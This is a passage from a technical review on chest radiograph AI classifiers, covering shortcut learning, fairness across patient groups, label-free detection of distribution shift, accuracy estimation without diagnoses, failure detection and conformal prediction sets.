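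Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of radiographs with a pneumothorax and 2% of those without one show a chest drain, and that a classifier detects only drains. Its sensitivity for pneumothorax would be 80%, its specificity 98% and its AUC 0.89. It would score similarly at any hospital where drains appeared at similar rates in both groups, but it would miss every patient with an undiagnosed pneumothorax, because they would not yet have a drain.

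Zech and colleagues argued this point without measuring it. Using edited radiographs, Pérez-García and colleagues showed that a network can depend heavily on drains, but almost every drain in its training data appeared with a pneumothorax. Rafferty and Rajan list breathing tubes, pacemakers and defibrillators as other devices a network might rely on, but they don't measure their effect. A developer could check for the problem by calculating sensitivity separately for patients without a device, but someone would have to record which images show one.

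### Testing a dataset for shortcuts

Researchers have since tried to find shortcuts before training a diagnostic classifier. One approach is to train a network to identify which dataset an image came from. Rafferty and Rajan did this with the four large public datasets. They kept only the PA views, but their network still correctly identified the source of at least 99.9% of the images from Boston, the NIH and Alicante, and 89.7% of those from Stanford.

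Such a test shows that a shortcut is available, but a diagnostic classifier may not use it. In Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort, the hospitals were presumably as recognizable as in the other cohorts, but knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, and the internal and external AUCs were almost equal.

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a test that ties a particular image property to the label. They took 46,894 normal radiographs from Boston, divided them at random into two groups, and changed the contrast or sharpness of one group. Since neither group showed disease, a network that learned to separate them could only have learned the difference in contrast or sharpness.

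The researchers tested each of these detector networks on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. A good detector should not separate those patients by diagnosis, and the AUCs were close to 0.5. After the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of the positive images, the AUC was 1.00.

Next, Zhang and colleagues applied the detectors to other collections. On COVIDx, a widely used public dataset assembled from several sources, sharpness alone separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84, and contrast alone with an AUC of 0.81. On three collections that medical researchers had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Finally, they trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images and tested both on those three collections.

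| Training data | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Spain | US multi-hospital collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing by internal AUC would have picked the COVIDx classifier, which was hardly better than chance elsewhere. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrast and sharpness, because COVIDx probably contains other shortcuts too. It does support DeGrave and Janizek's advice in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. In their experience, better data made a large difference and a new network design made little.

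Cleaning the images helps less reliably. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, built software that, among other things, erases text and markers and fills in the gaps. It removed all text and markers from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had none to remove. A network trained on the original images to recognize the view became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, so it had relied on the text. Networks trained on cleaned images did well whether or not the text was present.

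Visible text is only one of the cues to an image's source. *Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2021) reports that networks trained on a combination of datasets still learned where an image came from after the researchers had blacked out everything except the lungs, and classified as well as before. Differences in contrast and sharpness remain within the lungs, and a filter that removed them all could also remove signs of disease.

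### Age, sex and race

Networks can recognize a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest radiograph, so a classifier can use these as shortcuts too. If older patients in the training data have an enlarged heart more often, the classifier may raise the score of anyone who looks old and lower the score of anyone who looks young. It will then miss more of the young patients who have an enlarged heart.

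In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest radiographs from Boston and tested them on five other datasets, from Stanford, Bethesda (the NIH dataset and a pneumothorax dataset), Alicante and Hanoi. Each network predicted one of four labels: cardiomegaly, effusion, pneumothorax or "no finding". They measured fairness by the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the network missed. For "no finding", a miss meant declaring a sick patient healthy.

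The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points in networks trained in the ordinary way. Yang and colleagues measured how much each network had encoded about a patient's group by freezing its layers and training a simple model to predict the group from their output. The gap tended to be larger when this prediction was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and "no finding" and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax.

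Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across networks does not prove that the networks used the information. A gap can also arise because a classifier correctly accounts for how common a disease is in each group. If it is rarer in young patients, accurate probabilities will be lower for them, and more of their cases will fall below a single threshold. Closing the gap then makes the probabilities less accurate for at least one group. Yang and colleagues observed this conflict for "no finding", where networks with smaller gaps between groups had larger differences in calibration. They also note that some characteristics, such as sex in breast cancer, do cause disease, and that a classifier should use these in proportion to their true effect.

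#### Why fairness at the source may not transfer

Several training methods reduced the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUC. Some gave more weight to smaller groups or to those with the most errors, and others removed information about the group from the network. The networks with the highest AUC in Boston still tended to have the highest AUC at the other hospitals, but fairness did not carry over as consistently. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic. For effusion and age, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). The correlation was negative in five combinations, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

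A little arithmetic explains how this can happen. The gap at the target is the gap at the source plus the difference between the two groups' changes in error rate:

gap at target = gap at source + (change for group 1 − change for group 2).

Making a network fair at the hospital where it was trained does not prevent its error rates from changing by different amounts for different groups at another hospital. One network trained at Stanford misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about three points. Any of the shifts between hospitals could open such a gap if it affected one group more than the other.

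#### Which networks stayed fairest

A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight ways of choosing a network using only data from Boston, and considered only networks with an AUC close to the best. For each method, they measured how much larger the chosen network's fairness gap was at the new hospitals than that of the fairest network available, and averaged the difference over 42 combinations of dataset, label and patient characteristic.

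Choosing networks whose internal numbers contained the least information about the patient's group led, on average, to a smaller gap outside Boston than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. The best of the training methods was DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), in which a second network predicts the group from those numbers and the training penalizes the classifier when the prediction is correct. One explanation is that a network without information about age cannot apply Boston's link between age and disease in a place where the link is different.

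The published p-values for these comparisons are as small as 10^−117, but a rank test on 42 results per method cannot produce a value that small. The test must have treated repeated resamples of the same results as separate observations, so the p-values greatly overstate how certain the advantage is. The advantage is also an average, so a network chosen this way could still have a large gap at a particular hospital. Yang and colleagues advise hospitals to keep measuring error rates for each group after they start using a classifier.

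## Whether a shift can be detected without knowing the diagnoses

A hospital can measure a classifier's error rates only after someone has established the diagnoses, which may take weeks or never happen. The radiographs and the classifier's scores are available immediately, so monitoring software compares recent radiographs or scores with those from a reference set on which the classifier worked well, and raises an alarm if they differ.

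### Detectable, relevant and harmful shifts

Detecting a shift does not show whether the classifier has become worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties of a shift. A shift is detectable if a statistical test can tell the new data from the reference data, relevant to the task if it changes the classifier's outputs, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

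They demonstrated the difference by applying two DenseNet-121 networks, one trained at Stanford and one in Boston, to NIH radiographs. One test used the networks' internal features, the 1,024 numbers in *h*, reduced to 64. Another used the outputs *z* for five findings. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 new ones.

To make a shift that was detectable and nothing else, they altered *h* directly. The outputs are *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* holds the weights for all the findings. If δ is a change for which *W*δ = 0, then

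*W*(*h* + δ) + *b* = *Wh* + *b*.

Because the networks have 1,024 features and only 18 outputs, the features can change in many ways without changing the outputs. Badea and colleagues added changes of this kind, in three sizes, to each network's features, and every patient's score stayed the same. The feature test raised an alarm in all six cases and the output test in none.

They also made a shift that was relevant but harmless by one measure. Adding the same amount to *z* for every image changed the scores but not the AUC. It slightly worsened the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (0 or 1). When they repeated this with two other network designs, the feature test missed all six shifts, but the output test caught all four of the larger ones.

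A shift can also be harmful without changing the images or the scores, if hazy areas that used to indicate pneumonia now mostly come from heart failure. The experiment doesn't include such a case, because every altered image kept its original label.

Badea and colleagues then distorted the radiographs in 30 ways, including changes of brightness, blur, noise and rotation. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. In a typical distortion, about 87% of the change in the features that the feature test responded to (measured by its squared size) lay in directions that had no direct effect on the five outputs. Calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of network and distortion.

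Next they tested whether the size of a signal predicts the size of the harm. When harm was measured by the Brier score, the best predictor was the change in the average predicted probability, with a mean error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average harm. The feature signals did no better than that guess. When harm was measured by loss of AUC, a feature signal had the lowest error, and the change in average probability did worse than guessing the average. A hospital would therefore have to decide which kind of harm it wants to detect before choosing what to monitor.

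These rankings may not hold for better classifiers or real changes of equipment. The two main networks had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 set in advance, and software produced all the distortions. The null result with *W*δ = 0 follows from algebra, so it doesn't depend on how well the networks classify or how the distortions were produced.

### Why images and scores do not determine accuracy

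Suppose two hospitals each take 1,000 radiographs and the two sets are identical. The classifier gives the same scores at both and flags the same 100 images. Of the 100 flagged patients, 80 have pneumonia at hospital A but only 20 do at hospital B, where most of the others have heart failure that looks the same on the film.

Any method that uses only the images and the scores receives the same input from both hospitals, so it must return the same estimate, *g*, of the positive predictive value. Its errors, |*g* − 0.8| at A and |*g* − 0.2| at B, add up to at least 0.6, so the estimate is wrong by at least 30 percentage points at one of the hospitals. Always guessing 50% is wrong by exactly 30 points at both, so no such method has a smaller worst-case error than that guess.

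More unlabeled images would not help. The positive predictive value is the average of *P*(*Y* = 1|*x*) over the flagged images *x*. Unlabeled images show which *x* occur and how often, but give no information about *P*(*Y* = 1|*x*). Any estimate of accuracy without diagnoses therefore requires an assumption about how the new hospital's diagnoses relate to the old one's.

One such assumption is covariate shift, under which *P*(*Y*|*X*) is the same at both places. The hospital can then use the source data to estimate the probability of pneumonia for each kind of image, and average it over its own flagged images to estimate the fraction with pneumonia. A and B can't both satisfy this assumption, because the same image would need two different probabilities of pneumonia. The estimate also requires that the source data contain images like the new ones.

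For radiographs, this assumption is most plausible within one department, when the mix of patients changes but the same radiologists apply the same criteria and their readings are the labels. It is doubtful between hospitals, as the disagreement over the relabeled NIH images suggests. If the label is the disease itself, an outbreak breaks the assumption even within one hospital.

The other common assumption is label shift, under which *P*(*X*|*Y*) stays the same and only the frequency of the disease changes. If a classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, and a share π of patients have pneumonia, it will flag a share

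0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π.

If the model flags 17% of a hospital's patients, the hospital can conclude that the prevalence π is 10% and that 47% of the flags are right. If the model flags 34%, π is about 34% and 81% of the flags are right. Here too, A and B can't both fit, because equal flag rates would imply equal predictive values.

Label shift is a reasonable approximation for pneumonia in winter and summer at one hospital with unchanged machines. It is a poor one for a move between hospitals, because the AUC usually changes too. A hospital can sometimes rule out label shift from the new scores alone, because under label shift their distribution must be a mixture of the source's score distributions for sick and healthy patients. Scores that fit such a mixture could still have arisen in some other way.

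### Comparing scores and comparing images

The simplest detectors compare scores. For each finding, the software calculates *F*(*s*), the share of images with a score of *s* or less, in the reference set and in the new set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

*D* = max over *s* of |*F*_ref(*s*) − *F*_new(*s*)|.

In the invented example of 1,000 patients, 75% scored 40% or less. If pneumonia rose from 10% to 25% of patients and looked the same as before, 67.5% would score 40% or less. This gap is the largest at any score, so *D* is 0.075. With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, chance alone produces a gap above 0.068 about 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.075 would raise an alarm.

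A classifier with 14 findings needs 14 such tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, at least one would raise a false alarm about half the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. In the example, this raises the cutoff from 0.068 to 0.089, and the rise in pneumonia no longer triggers an alarm. The hospital would need about 800 new images to bring the cutoff down to 0.075.

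Detectors that compare images first turn each radiograph into a short list of numbers, *z*, with a neural network called an encoder. (This *z* is a description of the image, not the classifier's output.) They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between *m* reference images and *n* new images, which Roschewitz and colleagues estimate as

MMD² = [1 / *m*(*m* − 1)] Σ κ(*z_i*, *z_j*) + [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σ κ(*z′_i*, *z′_j*) − [2 / *mn*] Σ κ(*z_i*, *z′_j*).

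The first two sums run over pairs of different images from the same set, and the last over pairs with one image from each set. The function κ(*z*, *z′*) = e^(−‖*z* − *z′*‖² / 2σ) measures similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. Here σ is the median distance between images. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. The result is close to 0 if both sets come from the same distribution, and would be close to 2 if each set consisted of near-identical images and the two sets looked nothing alike.

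A permutation test converts MMD² into a *p*-value. The software pools all the images, repeatedly splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD² for each split. The *p*-value is roughly the share of random splits that give an MMD² at least as large as the observed value.

Roschewitz and colleagues compared output tests and feature tests on chest radiographs, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Each often missed shifts that the other detected. Output tests were clearly better at detecting a change in how common a disease was, while feature tests caught fewer than half of these changes on average. But when the researchers changed the proportion of chest radiographs that came from women, output tests detected the change less than 5% of the time. In sets of 250 mammography examinations, output tests caught only 25% of scanner changes, while feature tests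 caught at least 80% with every encoder that had received any training.

The pneumonia classifier's features were poor at revealing a change in the ratio of male to female patients, probably because its training favored features that help predict pneumonia. Encoders trained without labels detected 85% of these changes with 250 new images and all of them with 1,000. One of these encoders was trained only on everyday photographs, so a hospital wouldn't need to train its own.

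Failing to detect a change in the proportion of men and women may not matter much. When Yang and colleagues tested a Stanford network in Boston, its miss rate was about three percentage points higher for sick women than for sick men. If women fell from 44% to 25% of the sick patients, the overall miss rate would fall by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. A new scanner can do far more harm, and output tests often failed to detect scanner changes too.

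### Telling a change in prevalence from a change in the images

The right correction depends on what has changed, so Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two kinds of test into a procedure for identifying the type of shift.

1. Compare the scores with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and the images with MMD, and apply the Bonferroni correction to all the *p*-values together. If none is significant, stop.
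2. Estimate from the new scores how common the disease has become, on the assumption that it looks the same as before.
3. Resample the reference set, whose labels are known, until the disease is equally common in it.
4. Compare the images again. If they no longer differ significantly, report a prevalence shift.
5. If they still differ, compare the scores again. If the scores differed before the resampling and no longer do, report a change in both prevalence and images. Otherwise report a change in the images alone.

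With 500 new images, the procedure correctly classified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner changes. Mixed shifts were harder to classify. With 1,000 images, the procedure correctly classified 85% of them overall, but only about three-quarters of those in the Alicante radiographs.

The estimate in step 2 is the weak point. If a new scanner raises the scores, the software will overestimate the frequency of pneumonia and resample the reference set to match. The scores may then agree, in which case the software will report a prevalence shift in step 5 that has not happened. The high success rate for scanner changes suggests that this was uncommon in these datasets, but the researchers made the shifts by varying the mix of existing images, and a new scanner could behave differently.

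The procedure also can't distinguish a change of scanner from a change of patients, as Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge. It has no category for hospitals A and B either, because it stops at step 1 when the images and scores are identical.

### Monitoring a hospital through COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on a naturally occurring change. They used 239,235 frontal chest radiographs taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They repeatedly drew 500 images from each of two periods of about 30 days, separated by 30 days, and compared the two samples using MMD. The test used both the classifier's outputs and features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images.

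The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. The classifier's average AUC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data.

The result could equally be read as a false alarm about the classifier, which still ranked patients as well as before. The labels make it hard to choose between these readings. They came from the CheXpert labeling program, which has no label for COVID-19, so the AUC could not measure how well the classifier handled the new disease. An average over many findings can also hide a decline in one. In further experiments, Kore and colleagues found that measures for single findings changed more than the averages but were also noisy.

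They then created shifts by replacing part of a sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected the shift when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to make up an extra 30%. With 500 images, the *p*-value never fell below 0.1, however many men they added. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 only when men made up an extra 40% of the sample.

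This is much worse than the 85% detection rate with 250 images that Roschewitz and colleagues report for changes in sex mix. The most likely reason is the encoder, since an autoencoder has to reproduce the whole image and subtle features may have little influence on its encoding. However, the hospitals and the sizes of the shifts also differed. A hospital that uses another encoder therefore cannot safely rely on a published sample size.

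### One score for the whole data stream

A monitoring system can also use the information stored with each image. *CHEXSTRAY* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) combined three sources: the image file's metadata (such as age, sex, view and machine manufacturer), an encoding of the image, and the classifier's outputs. Every day, the system compared the last 30 days of data with a reference set, using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for quantities and chi-square tests for categories. It standardized each result by its normal fluctuation and added the results into one "concordance" score, giving more weight to those that had tracked the AUC in earlier data.

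Soin and colleagues tested the method on radiographs taken in Alicante in 2014, using a classifier meant for frontal views. When they added lateral views, the AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the concordance score fell to about −4. When they removed the frontal views, the AUC fell to about 0.75 and the concordance score to −8. The test imitates a plausible filter failure, though simply checking the view recorded in the metadata would also have caught it.

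In another test, Soin and colleagues added three children's radiographs for every adult one. Concordance fell sharply, but the AUC for pneumonia fell much less. They still consider the alarm appropriate, because regulators don't usually clear such classifiers for children. A hospital may have good reason to stop using a classifier on a group of patients it was never tested on, even if it works for them.

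The agreement between concordance and AUC is weaker evidence than it looks. In the main experiment, the researchers lowered the AUC by keeping sick patients with low scores and healthy patients with high ones, and they had set the weights using similarly difficult images. They also assumed that the relation between images and diagnoses stayed fixed, which excludes the case where monitoring without diagnoses must fail.

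### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods estimate accuracy directly. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* argues that drift detection doesn't adequately measure a shift's effects, and offers a way to estimate performance on tabular data. For images, most methods start from the classifier's confidence scores. If these are calibrated at the new hospital, the average score of the flagged patients equals the positive predictive value. For the unflagged patients, the average of one minus the score equals the share of negative results that are right. Combining these averages with the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients gives estimates of sensitivity, specificity and other measures based on counts of right and wrong answers.

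Scores are often not calibrated. In the example of 1,000 patients, the 250 flagged patients have an average score of 76%, but only 28% of them have pneumonia. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested two ways to correct for this with labeled source data. One subtracts the source gap of 48 percentage points from the average score of flagged patients at the new hospital. If that average is 74%, the estimate is 26%. The other finds the score that 28% of flagged source patients exceed, then uses the share of flagged patients above that score at the new hospital as the estimate.

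Researchers trained classifiers for effusion, cardiomegaly and pneumothorax on the Stanford, Alicante and NIH data, estimated their accuracy without using the diagnoses, and compared the estimates with the true accuracy. The estimates were off by 0.007 on average at the source hospital and by 0.05 at the other hospitals. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but 0.05 is close to the average AUC loss of 0.064 that Pooch and colleagues found between hospitals, so the estimate could miss a loss of that size.

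Flühmann and colleagues tested the methods on two artificial shifts. In the first, they added white bars to the sides of radiographs, mostly those showing an effusion, and trained a classifier on the images. As they made the bars misleading in the test images, estimated accuracy fell less than actual accuracy, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong. In the second, they varied the frequency of effusion from 5% to 95%. Every method had large errors for at least some measures once the frequency moved away from the original 38%.

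A newer tool, MOVAL, uses a separate correction for each diagnosis. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested it on everyday photographs, skin lesions and MRI scans, mainly under changes in how the images were made. In the classification tasks, separate corrections reduced the average error in estimated AUC from 9.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and in estimated positive predictive value from 31 to 27 points. A classifier whose flags are right half the time could easily get an estimate of 25% or 75%. None of the images were chest radiographs, so the errors for those may be smaller or larger.

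Ranking classifiers is easier than estimating how good each one is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) ranked six pretrained models by how well they would detect pneumonia in Alicante. The method groups the unlabeled images by score. For each group, it trains one small classifier as if every image showed pneumonia and another as if none did, then tests both on labeled source images. If one classifier does much better than the other, the group probably consists mostly of sick or mostly of healthy patients, which means the model has separated them well.

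When a small classifier was trained for each of the six models on source data, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true one, meaning that one pair of neighbors was in the wrong order. Ranking the models by their AUC on source data did about as well, with correlations of 0.829 to 1, so the classifier method helped mainly when few labeled source images were available. The researchers had also equalized the frequency of pneumonia between source and target, which removed one of the shifts that a hospital would face. Even the top-ranked model may perform poorly.

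*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates the shift in advance, so the diagnoses are still known. For classifiers trained on the Alicante data, simulated changes of scanner and sex predicted the real changes in performance with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional image distortion. They predicted the order of the results less well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.49, which means that about three-quarters of the pairs were in the right order. A hospital can use this approach only for changes it anticipates.

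### False alarms, sample size and delay

A test with a 5% error rate raises a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty. Badea and colleagues observed about this rate on unaltered images, with one or two alarms in each series of 30 comparisons. Roschewitz and colleagues also found about this rate on most of their datasets. A hospital that tests one classifier every week would get two or three false alarms a year, and a hospital that tests ten would get about 26. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing, so some of the dips in their *p*-values may be due to chance.

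Larger samples reduce the number of missed shifts, but they also make trivial differences statistically significant. With 100,000 images in each set, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for one finding would flag a shift if the two distributions differed by 0.6 of a percentage point. Soin and colleagues found *p*-values noisy, so they tracked the size of the difference instead.

Collecting a large sample also takes time. Trillium's three sites supplied about 130 usable images a day, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month. A hospital that takes 20 a day would need more than six months to collect 4,000, and 25 days to collect even 500. A rolling window adds to the delay. If a hospital replaces its only X-ray machine, images from the new machine make up less than a quarter of a 30-day window after the first week. By the time the alarm sounds, clinicians will have read hundreds or thousands of results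 from the changed data.

Badea and colleagues recommend that a hospital check its machines and image processing when an alarm is based on the images alone. They recommend withdrawing or recalibrating a classifier only with further evidence from its outputs, from diagnoses or from a rule agreed in advance. Kore and colleagues treat an alarm mainly as a signal to pay for new labels.

A few diagnoses can show whether a shift has occurred, even when no number of unlabeled images could. If hospitals A and B each checked 20 of their flagged patients, A would expect to find 16 with pneumonia and B would expect to find 4. A would have about a 0.3% chance of finding 10 or fewer. Missed cases take more work to find. If one unflagged patient in 100 has pneumonia, a hospital has to check 100 of them on average to find one case.

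## Whether confidence scores and heatmaps reveal a wrong result

A clinician who receives an alarm about a hospital's data still does not know which patients' results to doubt. For that, the software would have to mark individual results as probably wrong before anyone knows the diagnosis, which researchers call failure detection. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines a silent failure as an error that the classifier makes with a high confidence score.

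The usual measure of failure detection is again an AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct result has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, a threshold of 50% flagged 250 patients, and 180 of the flags were wrong. Of the 70 correct flags, 40 had a score of 87% and 30 had a score of 69%. Of the wrong flags, 60 had a score of 87% and 120 had a score of 69%. If these scores are used as the measure of confidence, the correct flag ranks higher in 4,800 of the 12,600 pairs and ties in another 6,000, which gives an AUC of 0.62. The same scores separated patients with and without pneumonia with an AUC of 0.80. Separating correct flags from wrong ones is harder because all the flagged radiographs already have high pneumonia scores.

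### Wrong results and unusual images

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much a new image differs from the training images, for example by measuring the distance between the network's internal features for each. This is useful for catching a knee radiograph sent to a chest classifier, but an unusual image is not necessarily misread. Networks can identify a radiograph's hospital almost perfectly, so a sensitive enough detector could reject every image from Hanoi. Yet the NIH-trained networks of Chapagai and colleagues ranked patients better on the Hanoi images than on NIH images.

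A classifier can also misclassify an image that resembles its training images. Bungert and colleagues found examples in photographs of skin lesions from a hospital they had left out of training. Some malignant lesions from that hospital were small, bright and round, like the benign lesions in the training data, and the classifier classified them as benign with high confidence.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Baur, Samek and Ma (2025) tested 13 methods on both tasks with the Boston radiographs. To make unusual images, they added noise, blur, dark corners and other distortions that together lowered the classifier's AUC by about 20%. The methods separated distorted from unaltered radiographs with AUCs ranging from 0.55 to 0.99. Most scored between 0.70 and 0.75 at separating correct from wrong answers, including some that had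 recognized the distortions almost perfectly.

Subtler differences between images are harder to detect. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a detector that recognized scans of the wrong organ without error, but its average AUC was only 0.70 for scans from a different patient population and 0.68 for scans with different diagnoses.

A detector also needs a cutoff above which it warns the clinician. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which used scans from 73 sites, points out that setting this cutoff requires examples of both failures and successes from the place where the software will run. A good classifier rarely fails, so finding enough failures by hand takes a long time.

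### Confidence and agreement

The simplest confidence score is the distance between the classifier's output and the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues measure it in log-odds. For a score *p* and a threshold *t*, the margin is

*m* = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − log[*t* / (1 − *t*)].

The classifier flags the finding when the margin *m* is positive, and its confidence is |*m*|. Thresholds for rare findings are often far below 50%, so the classifier can flag a finding with high confidence even when the score is modest. With a threshold of 10%, a score of 40% has a margin of 1.8, about the same as a score of 87% with a threshold of 50%.

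If disease frequency changes, the confidence scores become miscalibrated but keep their order, so flags with higher scores are still more likely to be right. If the images change, the order can become unreliable too, because a shortcut such as a left-right marker can raise or lower a score regardless of the disease.

A second approach is to change the image slightly and see whether the score changes. Chapagai and colleagues compared the score for each radiograph with the score for its mirror image. Other methods compare the scores of several networks (an ensemble), or run one network repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout). Agreement does not guarantee that the result is right, because all versions of the network can make the same error if they rely on the same shortcut.

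Ensembles can in theory separate two reasons for doubt. If two networks both give a probability of 50%, the image itself may be ambiguous. If one gives 10% and the other 90%, the average is also 50%, but the networks have learned different things, and more training data might resolve the disagreement. The usual calculation measures ambiguity as the average entropy of the individual predictions, and disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus that amount. The entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit in both cases, so disagreement is 0 bits in the first and 0.53 in the second. Disagreement should be large for unfamiliar images. When Baur and colleagues tested this, the two measures were strongly correlated for almost all methods, and the ambiguity measure was often just as good at recognizing distorted images.

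Bungert and colleagues tested confidence scores on radiographs from a hospital left out of training. They pooled images from Stanford, Boston and the NIH, and trained DenseNet-121 networks without either the NIH or the Stanford images, which they used for testing. They then sorted the results by confidence, calculated the error rate among the most confident one, two, three and so on, and averaged these rates. For the simplest score, the highest probability the network assigns to any answer, the average was 15.3% on images from hospitals used in training, 18.6% on distorted images and 23.1% on images from the left-out hospital. Monte Carlo dropout lowered the last figure to 22.1%, and none of the other methods did better.

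The rise to 23.1% could come from the classifier making more errors, from the confidence score separating errors from correct answers less well, or both. Differences in labeling could also make some correct answers count as errors. But the poor results of the more elaborate methods agree with *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022), which compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets without any change of hospital and found that no advanced method consistently beat the simplest one.

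Errors may still cluster in recognizable kinds of images. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-Ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi et al. (2026) grouped radiographs by how their signal was divided between coarse and fine detail, and found that a classifier's errors were concentrated in certain groups. A clinician could be more suspicious of results in those groups, but could not tell from the group alone which results were wrong.

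### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The simplest version provides a 90% guarantee in three steps.

1. For each of *n* patients with known labels, subtract from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The result is large when the classifier was badly wrong.
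2. Sort these *n* values and take the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
3. For a new patient, include every label whose value is no higher than the cutoff.

If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the *n* earlier ones, the value for the true label is equally likely to take any position in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated or inaccurate.

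If a hospital calibrates on the 1,000 invented patients, the cutoff is the 901st value, 0.69. Similar new patients would get the following sets.

| Score for pneumonia | Prediction set | Patients | Sets with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | Pneumonia | 100 | 40 |
| 69% | Both labels | 150 | 150 |
| 40% | Both labels | 290 | 290 |
| 17% | No pneumonia | 460 | 450 |
| All | | 1,000 | 930 |

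The sets contain the true label for 93% of patients, as guaranteed. However, 60 of the 100 patients whose set contains only "pneumonia" do not have it, and another 440 patients get a set that rules nothing out. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) warns about both problems. The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it does not apply separately to patients whose set contains only one label, and sets are often uninformative when there are only two possible labels.

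Average coverage can look good on chest radiographs. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that its prediction sets reached the target coverage in every test, including those on radiographs. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) reports coverage of 96.5% against a target of 90%. In theory, such results are expected when the calibration and test images come from the same source.

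Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee no longer applies at another hospital. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumors in tissue slides from three clinics and tested them on slides from two others. The prediction sets contained the true label as often as targeted at the original clinics, but not at the new ones. Coverage also fell short when the researchers kept the original slides and changed only the proportion with tumors. In mammography, *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) found that sets at an external hospital missed the true label much more often, even though they were larger.

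A change in disease frequency can change overall coverage, because coverage usually differs between the sick and the healthy. For a small public collection of chest radiographs, *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports coverage of 90.0% overall, 92.0% for patients with pneumonia and 84.2% for those without. If nine patients in ten had no pneumonia and nothing else changed, overall coverage would fall to 85%. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) explains that calculating a separate cutoff for each label prevents this, because the guarantee then holds within each group whatever its size.

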